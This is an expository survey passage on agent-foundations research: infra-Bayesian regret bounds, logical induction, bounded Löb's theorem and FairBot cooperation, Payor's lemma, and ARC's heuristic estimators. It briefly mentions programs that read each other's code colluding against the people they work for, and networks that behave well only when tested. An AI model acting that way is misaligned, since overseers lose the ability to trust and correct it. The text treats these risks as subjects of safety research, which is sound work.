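The agent keeps to its plan. The general rule also rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 or 1 keeps its value, but this changes nothing here. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every choice, and the rule gives the same decisions as Bayes's rule.

This consistency makes the agent's best bet depend on a payment in a case that it knows did not occur. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would bet on red both before and after the observation. People who think that only the remaining possibilities should matter will count this against the theory. But an agent that uses the worst-case rule and ignores excluded cases will sometimes abandon its own plans, as the urn example shows.

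### Newcomb's problem

Judging whole plans also helps when someone can predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. If the predictor is right with probability q, the expected winnings are

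- opaque box only: 10q
- both boxes: 1 + 10(1 − q) = 11 − 10q.

Taking one box earns more on average when the predictor's accuracy, q, is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, it earns an average of $9, compared with $2 for taking both. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends taking both because the predictor has already filled the boxes.

Aryal and colleagues found that their infra-Bayesian agent chose the better option at every accuracy they tried, but they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because they let the probabilities depend on the agent's policy. Any agent that compared policies this way would have done equally well, with or without sets of distributions. Kosoy makes a stronger claim for the general theory, in which an agent can have hypotheses about environments that respond to its policy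 and learn which is true. Kosoy knows of no other approach to unrealizable learning that reproduces this result.

### Which theorems carried over

To state a regret bound for sets of distributions, Kosoy had to change the definition of regret. It now measures how far the agent falls short of the highest value that the true hypothesis guarantees, rather than of what the best arm actually pays. Kosoy describes this weaker standard as a necessary concession. If arm 1 in the earlier example always paid with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, an agent that kept choosing arm 2 would earn an average of 0.3 less per round than it could have, but would have no regret under the new definition.

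The idea behind UCB carries over with this change. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out, finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves unspecified. If the outcomes fit the hypothesis, the agent gets at least the guaranteed reward, which is at least what the true hypothesis guarantees. If they don't fit, the agent can remove the hypothesis and many similar ones.

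The table gives the main bounds, leaving out logarithms and some constants that depend on the problem. D is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. In a linear bandit, linear equations relate the arms to their expected outcomes.

| Problem | Growth of regret | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear bandit | D√N | Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008) |
| Linear bandit with sets | D²√N | Kosoy (2024) |
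| Linear bandit with sets | D√N | Appel and Kosoy (2025) |
| Reinforcement learning with sets: S states, A actions, N episodes of H steps | H√(S³AN) | Appel and Kosoy (2025) |
| A special linear bandit with sets, in polynomial time | √N | Kosoy and Pathak (2026) |

Kosoy also proved that, as in the classical theory, regret grows only logarithmically with N when there is a suitable gap between good and bad choices. For the reinforcement learning problem, the best earlier bound grew as N^(2/3).

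Appel and Kosoy had to replace the inequality behind the Bayesian guarantee. Their substitute works like a prediction market, an idea that came partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The true hypothesis's bettor profits whenever the odds are far from every distribution in its set. Since that bettor's wealth can't exceed the total, the odds can't stay that far from the set for long.

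With n hypotheses, the total error is at most ln(2n/δ), except with probability δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1%, this bound is about 12.2, compared with 6.9 for the Bayesian bound, which uses a different measure of error. The new argument closely resembles the old one because both rely on the true hypothesis starting with a fixed share of a limited total.

When a set of distributions replaces a single one, an accurate prediction can overestimate the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis perfectly but is too high. Appel and Kosoy fix this by adding a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

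### What became weaker

The bounds in the new theory are less exact. Appel and Kosoy determine which families of hypotheses allow regret to grow more slowly than N raised to some fixed power below 1, if the agent can estimate outcomes well enough. But their upper and lower bounds can be far apart. In one case the upper bound is N^(3/4) and the lower bound is √N.

Some simple-looking families are also very hard to learn. Kosoy's bounds contain a number that measures the angle between a hypothesis's equations and the boundary of the possible outcomes. As this angle shrinks to zero, the regret in one family grows at least as fast as about N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. If D is 21, the regret grows at least as fast as about N^0.9, so the agent barely improves. Kosoy's theorem therefore needs restrictions on the shape of the convex sets that replace distributions,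 because allowing arbitrary ones would lose the guarantee.

Computation is a more serious problem. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for the case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the hypotheses are linear. They proved a bound of about N^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later improved to √N. Over a million rounds, that reduces the leading term from 10,000 to 1,000. But the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This case is not unusual, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

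In that case, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. Researchers in the program can't ignore these results, because its purpose is to describe agents smaller than their worlds.

Traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo, are a problem for the classical theory, and sets of distributions don't help with them either. Suppose that in one environment, taking action A first leads to a reward of 1 forever and taking action B first leads to −1 forever, while in another environment the rewards are reversed. No agent can have low regret in both, because its first choice is final.

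### The experiments of 2026

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They first gave it a single distribution in four ordinary bandit problems, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

Their most informative experiment used two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in random order. In "safe" worlds that was the whole setup, but in "risky" worlds the better-looking arm also occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered the worst case over the two kinds of world. The table shows results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest current value.

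| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These numbers fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once and the badly informed Bayesian about 64 times. In the mostly safe worlds, 39.6 is the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly reduced regret when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong, but its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's when the prior was right.

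The experiment doesn't test the main reason for the theory, because the Bayesian agent included the risky worlds among its hypotheses but gave them too little weight. It doesn't test the regret theorems either. Kosoy's algorithms are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, so if they treated "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses, they would try the better-looking arm often enough to find out which is true. The experimental agent was also pessimistic about which hypothesis is true, so it stopped exploring. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

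### Monotonicity and its repair

The theory's most disturbing consequence appeared in an extension of it, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which describes agents that don't treat their own place in the universe as special. Their hypotheses describe physical states and computations jointly, and a construction called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs. Such an agent judges outcomes by which computations are running, including those that amount to someone's experiences.

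In the original version, this led to the monotonicity principle, which requires the agent to act as though nothing had negative value. Suppose it could give a child an ice cream by creating a person who suffers. The theory gives an experience the same value whether it happens once or twice. In the worst case, the same suffering is already happening somewhere the agent can't see, and nobody is already enjoying that ice cream. Causing the suffering again therefore makes nothing worse, while providing the ice cream counts in full, so the agent accepts the trade.

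A critic argued that the problem isn't limited to this extension, and that any infra-Bayesian agent would have it if the agent cared less about each further copy of the same suffering. Kosoy replied that the principle also requires the assumption that, for all the agent knows, any computation might be running somewhere. Kosoy and Appel had adopted this assumption because it made hypotheses behave well when the agent refines its description of the world, but Kosoy did not know whether it was necessary.

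*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version. The repair of the Cohen–Lenstra model was similar, in that a bad prediction led researchers to change one assumption and keep the rest. The original result is still a warning, because an agent built on the first set of plausible definitions would have been willing to cause unlimited suffering.

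### Kosoy's case for a complete theory of agents

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, favors simple ones and maximizes expected reward. It then lists AIXI's flaws as a model of real agents. For example, no computer can run AIXI, it has no protection against traps, and it can value only what it observes directly.

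Kosoy's central argument is a dilemma about any aspect of agency that people don't understand. If an AI lacks it, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AIs. If an AI has it and nobody knows why or how, the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when they can't explain part of what they built. So every basic question about agency matters for alignment, even if nobody can name a specific danger it poses.

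The second half of the dilemma is weaker. Engineers often control things they can't fully explain, and some gaps in understanding may not affect an AI's goals. The argument is a good reason to study agency broadly, but it doesn't show that safety requires a complete theory.

Abram Demski raised a more technical doubt, asking whether infra-Bayesian agents are sure to settle on beliefs rather than oscillate between them, and noted that the conditions under which they can learn were still largely unknown. Kosoy replied that the absence of traps, meaning mistakes that can't be undone, is clearly enough for learning, for example when the world resets after each episode and the agent has finitely many hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 theorems later gave a much fuller answer for problems of this kind, but they don't cover a single run with traps.

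Another objection is that an agent that always assumes the worst would do terrible things, since almost anything would be better than what it expects. One reply is that the agent learns from what it sees. If a chair stays intact, some law must be preventing the worst from happening to it, so the agent has no reason to break the chair. This is a good answer for the parts of the world that the agent can observe, but the monotonicity problem came from parts that it can't.

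Critics also doubt that theorems about worlds without traps will help people build safe agents from language models. That depends partly on whether ideal agents resemble trained networks. Kosoy doesn't expect safety to come from improving such agents, and wants a theory of agents first, comparable to the information theory that engineers use to design communication systems. Demski is more hopeful about a practical version of infra-Bayesianism, and has listed scaling it up among possible routes to safer AI.

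Kosoy's plan depends on having enough time. In a 2025 discussion, Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. That estimate now looks optimistic after the AI advances of 2026, which included an improvement to Kosoy's regret bound, although the AI systems behind those advances could also speed up work on the theory.

### The five questions

1. *Does the proof transfer or only the statement, and what is the missing ingredient?* The missing ingredient was a single true distribution with which to compare the learner. UCB's optimism carried over with modest changes, and the betting argument replaced the Bayesian inequality. The statement survived only in a weaker form, because the agent now competes with a guarantee instead of the best available reward.

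2. *Is there a common generalization or a limiting case?* Infra-Bayesianism includes the Bayesian theory, since a set can have just one member. Kosoy and Appel designed it that way, so this is weak evidence. It matters more that choosing against a worst case has the same mathematical structure as a game between two players with opposite interests, for which many theorems already existed.

3. *Has the analogy passed early tests that it could have failed?* It has passed several. Regret close to √N might have been impossible for every interesting family, as it is for some of Kosoy's examples, but it is possible for linear bandits and for reinforcement learning with finitely many states. The case that motivated the theory remains a much harder test. Kosoy and Pathak say that the grain of truth problem, in which each of two learners needs the other among its hypotheses, is still open.

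4. *Is there a barrier result?* There are several partial ones. The NP-hardness results rule out fast learners for some natural families unless P = NP, and the example with permanent mistakes rules out low regret in worlds with traps. Neither excludes every useful family, but they make it unlikely that one general theorem will cover all the agents Kosoy wants to understand. The remaining hope is to find a family that is rich enough to describe the world and still easy to compute with.

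5. *What by-products remain if the analogy fails?* The regret bounds would keep their value for researchers who have no interest in AI alignment. Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, and its reinforcement learning bound improved on one that other researchers had proved while studying how agents learn to play against each other. For such a small group of researchers, this is a good return, and it makes the program worth pursuing even for someone who doubts that the full theory will be finished in time.

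## Limiting the computing power of an ideal reasoner

Infra-Bayesianism was designed for reasoners whose hypotheses don't include the true one, but its worst results concern limited computing time. Logical induction and bounded versions of Löb's theorem address that limit directly.

MIRI's researchers often chose to solve a problem with unlimited computation first, then look for a solution that needs less. Chess is the usual example. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out that a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Practical programs kept the tree of moves but stopped early and estimated who was ahead. Someone who couldn't describe even the unlimited program would not yet understand the problem. But the method is less safe than chess makes it look, because some theorems depend on having unlimited time. Berman and Hartmanis's conjecture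 may be an example.

### Bookies who know too much

Logical induction starts from the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the rules of probability. The argument treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, a bookie can sell it both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1, whether or not it rains. A reasoner whose prices obey the rules of probability can't suffer a sure loss of this kind.

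The argument sets too high a standard for reasoning about mathematical statements. Suppose a reasoner gives 10% to each possible value of some distant digit of π. A bookie who has computed the digit can buy a bet from the reasoner for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit has that value, making a certain profit of 90 cents. To be safe from every bookie, the reasoner would have to know every provable fact.

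I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that the rules should apply to a connection between statements only after the reasoner has proved it. This allows the 10% estimates, but it doesn't determine which estimates are reasonable before there is a proof. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution over all mathematical statements with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can even approximate it. One source of the difficulty was Haim Gaifman's 1964 requirement that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true claim about all numbers should approach certainty of it. No computable method can satisfy this requirement and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit. A method Demski published in 2012 was computable and consistent in the limit, but that guarantee alone allows a reasoner to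 hold absurd beliefs about a statement until someone proves it.

### The criterion

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, kept the bookies but limited their computing power. The definition has four parts:

- A market gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n.
- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems, for example all those with proofs of at most n symbols by day n.
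- A trader decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
- A plausible world on day n labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true.

A share of φ is worth $1 in worlds where φ is true and nothing in the others. A trader's holdings have a net value on each day in each world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

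For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents on each share bought so far. After that, every purchase adds a sure 50 cents, so the gains are unlimited and the trader exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", and the two shares cost 20 and 30 cents, then buying ten of each costs $5 and yields at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence on its own.

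### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such a market. The program first combines the traders into one firm. A computer can list all the efficient traders, and on day n the firm follows the first n of them. It runs a separate copy of each trader with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2 in total, but if any trader on the list could make unlimited gains, so could the firm.

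The program then looks for prices at which the firm can't profit. We can define an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because traders respond continuously to prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The program searches for fractions close enough to these prices to limit the firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm therefore never gains more than $1 in total, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

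Continuity also makes it possible to price paradoxical sentences. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, so buyers profit below that price and sellers profit otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A continuous trader has to pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and that price is stable.

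### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs have the same form. If the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the flaw. For example, if the price of a sentence forever swung between below 40 cents and above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and repeat, so every price must settle down. Other results of this kind are:

- In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.
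- If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.
- If no trader can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The market comes to expect that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail within any computable number of steps, if arithmetic is consistent. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.
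- Roughly speaking, if we ask for the probability of φ given that the market will later put it above 95%, the answer is at least 95%.

The result about sequences of theorems is the most striking, but a "day" is a step in the procedure, not a unit of time. The search for prices on day n may take extremely long, and a theorem prover given the same time might have found the proof. The market has an advantage only for sequences whose proofs grow in length faster than the market's running time.

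No logical inductor can come with a computable guarantee of how soon its beliefs become accurate. Suppose we could compute, for every statement φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were provable. We could then search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price was 1 − ε or lower. If φ has no proof, its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches would always succeed, so we could decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do.

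Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" and compare it with Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. They point out that practical methods, like his, pool the advice of many predictors and reward the accurate ones. This precedent is a good reason for hope, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the practical methods came from the ideal one.

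### Löb's theorem and programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem concerns a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, that can describe its own proofs. The sentence □φ means "S proves φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ. S can therefore prove "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already proves.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied this to programs that can read each other's source code. An older solution was to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself, but then a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. The paper's program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

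Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument, which is originally Vladimir Slepnev's, goes as follows:

1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. Hence (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection, which looked equally consistent at the start. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

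FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for this second proof in a stronger system, which assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If both searches used the same system, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with itself. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (early 2026), Demski calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem "very fragile" for this sort of reason.

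### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot, as described, searches through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues called their use of unlimited search a "bait-and-switch" and justified it by saying that bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known to logicians. Andrew Critch worked one out in detail in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

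Let □ₖφ mean that S proves φ in at most k symbols, and let φ[k] be a sentence that mentions k, such as "two FairBots that search proofs of up to k symbols cooperate". If S proves □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some number, then S also proves φ[k] for all k above some possibly larger number.

Löb's original proof uses an auxiliary sentence ψ, constructed to be equivalent to □ψ → φ.

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too.
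2. S can also verify the proof of ψ, so □ψ has a proof.
3. Together these give a proof of φ, so φ is true by the theorem's assumption.
4. This argument establishes □ψ → φ, which is ψ itself. So ψ has a proof, and φ follows.

When proof length is limited, each step uses some of the available symbols. Suppose we give ψ a limit of about (log k)² symbols. The argument in steps 1 to 3 covers all k at once, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, the space needed to write the number down. So ψ stays within its limit when k is large. Step 2 adds the most length, because a proof that verifies another proof is usually longer than the original. Critch assumed that its length grows only in proportion to the original's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that the length grows at most polynomially.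 Polynomial growth is slow enough, since any fixed power of (log k)² is far smaller than k when k is large.

So the proof carries over almost line by line, but the theorem adds the condition that k is large. The theorem limits the length of proofs, but not the time needed to find them. A FairBot that tries every string of up to 300 bits has to check about 4 × 10^90 strings before it can defect. Better searches exist, but deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, so a method that is always fast would imply P = NP.

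### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Payor's lemma is that if S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, by Yudhister Kumar, gives the whole proof:

1. x → (□x → x), because anything implies a true statement.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
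4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is a theorem.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This argument needs neither the auxiliary sentence ψ nor the computationally demanding step in which S verifies its own proof. To use it, each member of the group follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove □x → x". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it really will. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, he counts about 6 lines of logic to prove group cooperation this way, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem.

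### Replacing proof with high probability

Real agents rarely have proofs about one another, so it would be more useful to read □x as "the probability of x is above 90%". Löb's argument then fails at two steps. Step 3 combines two beliefs, and if each has a probability of 90%, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 80%. Step 2 fails if the reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately, since it may not know whether a probability is just above the threshold or just below.

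Löb's theorem is false for probabilities, so repairing the proof wouldn't help. Demski's counterexample is a reasoner that gives x a very low probability and knows that it does. It is confident that □x is false, and therefore confident of □x → x, but it doesn't believe x. Demski notes in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* that this failure is partly good news, because Löb's theorem also prevents a formal system from trusting its own proofs. A logical inductor can trust its future beliefs in a way that no such system can trust its theorems.

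Payor's lemma does better because line 2 of its proof requires only that if S proves x → y, then high confidence in x implies high confidence in y. This is true of probabilities, because y is then at least as probable as x. The proof never needs the stronger rule, which would combine two uncertain beliefs. Demski proposed the probabilistic version under the heading "too good to be true?", and Kumar argued that an existing logic of self-referential probabilities satisfies the rules it requires.

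Demski's counterexample also undermines the use of the lemma for cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates when it is confident of □x → x, and it meets an opponent that always defects. The program knows that x is false and that it will never give x a high probability. It is therefore confident that □x is false, and so confident of □x → x. It cooperates, and the opponent exploits it. The proof-based version is safe because S cannot prove that it has no proof of x. That would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Requiring the program to be confident of x as well would protect it, but then mutual defection becomes consistent again and the lemma no longer applies.

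LessWrong's topic page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still qualifies the benefits of a probabilistic version with "if it works out". The lemma looks sound, but a decision rule that uses it without being exploitable is missing.

### The five questions

| Question | Logical induction | Bounded Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ingredient | bookies who know every logical fact | proofs of any length |
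| Does the proof transfer? | the betting argument does, with conclusions only about the long run | yes, almost line by line |
| Common generalization or limiting case | prices obey the rules of probability in the limit | contains Löb's theorem as the case where φ doesn't mention k |
| Early tests | ten older requirements followed from the criterion | cooperation of bounded FairBots, predicted in 2014 and proved in 2016 |
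| Barrier results | no computable rate of convergence; Gaifman's requirement is out of reach | no fast general search for proofs unless P = NP; false for probabilities |
| By-products | a betting method that others reuse | Payor's lemma; results in game theory |

The early tests are the best evidence for logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements for good reasoning about mathematics, many of them decades old. They designed the algorithm to meet two, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and it met ten more as a result. Dawid counts this kind of unexpected connection in a theory's favor. But it isn't evidence that the algorithm performs well in a reasonable time, and the algorithm fails the efficiency requirement.

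The program also has by-products. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds for infra-Bayesianism drew partly on the program's betting method. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which cites logical induction, proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues the work on the barriers by presenting new limits on computable inductive logics.

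Löb's theorem transferred more completely to reasoners with limited computing power, but the result covers less. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that researchers have conjectured the outcomes of some matches between programs that can read one another, but have not been able to prove them. It also warns that such programs could collude against the people they work for. Other researchers still find the version with unlimited computing power more convenient. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for example, uses it to derive cooperation between FairBots.

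Bounded Löb's theorem is the more clearly successful transfer, because it kept both the statement and the proof of the original. Logical induction is the better reason to continue, because its method has already been useful outside the original problem. The natural next step for Löb's theorem, extending it from proof to probability, is known to fail. The survey suggests that when no proof is available, an agent could use the probability a logical inductor assigns to "my opponent will cooperate", but this would not supply a safe rule for acting on that probability.

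Both transfers replaced an infinite task with a finite one, but neither made it fast. A direct way to test whether logical induction can be fast is to choose a narrow domain and a set of very fast traders, use gradient descent to find approximately stable prices, and see whether the prices come to follow logical patterns, as Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016. A good result would be much stronger evidence of practical value than another theorem about the limit.

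## Replacing proof with heuristic argument

A logical inductor sets its probabilities by trading, without producing a reason for any particular one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates that rest on explicit reasons, like number theorists' estimates of how many twin primes there are. It hopes to use them on neural networks, for example to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic when such behavior is too rare to show up in tests. A full proof about a network with billions of parameters is infeasible, but a good estimate might not need one.

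### Best guesses that arguments can change

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) are looking for a heuristic estimator, a fast program that takes a formal definition of a number and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. The estimator returns a guess even with no arguments and revises it as people add them, whereas a proof checker settles nothing until someone supplies a valid proof.

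The default guess comes from the presumption of independence. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

For example, we can estimate how many numbers up to a million are not divisible by any square larger than 1. Let X be 1 if a random number is not divisible by 4, and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for 9. Then E[X] = 3/4 and E[Y] = 8/9, so about 2/3 of numbers should avoid both. Doing the same for the square of every prime gives

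(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)(1 − 1/49) … = 6/π² ≈ 0.607927,

or about 607,927 numbers. The true count is 607,926.

A hidden correlation can make such an estimate badly wrong. For example, a tiny network might have inputs u and v drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron outputs u if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same with u + v. Their average outputs are 0.399 and 0.564, so the presumption of independence gives 0.225 for the average of their product. The true value is 0.534. The estimate is missing the argument that both neurons depend on u, so they tend to be large together. The correlation between u and u + v is 1/√2, and putting this into a standard formula for correlated normal variables gives the true value.

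Christiano and colleagues warn that an estimator's probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new correlation. An estimate that a network fails once in a trillion runs could therefore be badly wrong, as Cramér's model was about primes that differ by 1.

They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, it should ignore irrelevant arguments, respect proofs, and estimate a sum by adding its estimates of the terms. The last requirement alone rules out some natural estimators. Suppose an estimator always picks the midpoint between the best proven bounds, and A and B are each 0 or 1 but nobody can prove anything more about them. It then assigns 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products must add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

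In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. Nobody requires every valid argument to improve the estimate, because if two hidden correlations cancel, pointing out only one of them makes the estimate worse.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

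The program depends on whether there are good arguments for an estimator to use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates can all be undone. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. An input is a hit if both it and its output end in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit, so we should expect about 2ⁿ hits. The chance of no hits is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is about 1 in 10^445 for n = 10.

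Some circuits have no hits for a simple reason, such as the circuit that flips every bit. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that a single polynomial-time program can check it:

- For every circuit without hits, some hint of polynomial length makes the program accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

If the program could never wrongly accept a circuit, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. Allowing some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker. ARC first tried a version about circuits that always output 1, but a program could check those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation.

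The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained network also looks like a coincidence. A network with random weights would almost never predict text well, so there should be an explanation of why a trained one does. ARC says a refutation might make it lose confidence that networks can be explained and change direction. It thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms, since some circuit might have no hits by pure luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so critics who accept the assumption could refute the conjecture by refuting any of those versions. But even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may be too hard to find.

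### A new target in 2025

ARC used to have no standard for deciding when an estimate was good enough. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) adopted the standard that an estimate should be at least as accurate as averaging the network's outputs on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. The paper's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is possible for every kind of network, given an explanation about as long as the network's description.

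The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. Neyman and colleagues have no formal definition of this, but they give an example. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. ARC is worried about networks that behave well whenever someone tests them, so it has a reason to want this answer even though it looks perverse.

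Using a system's structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a risk. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

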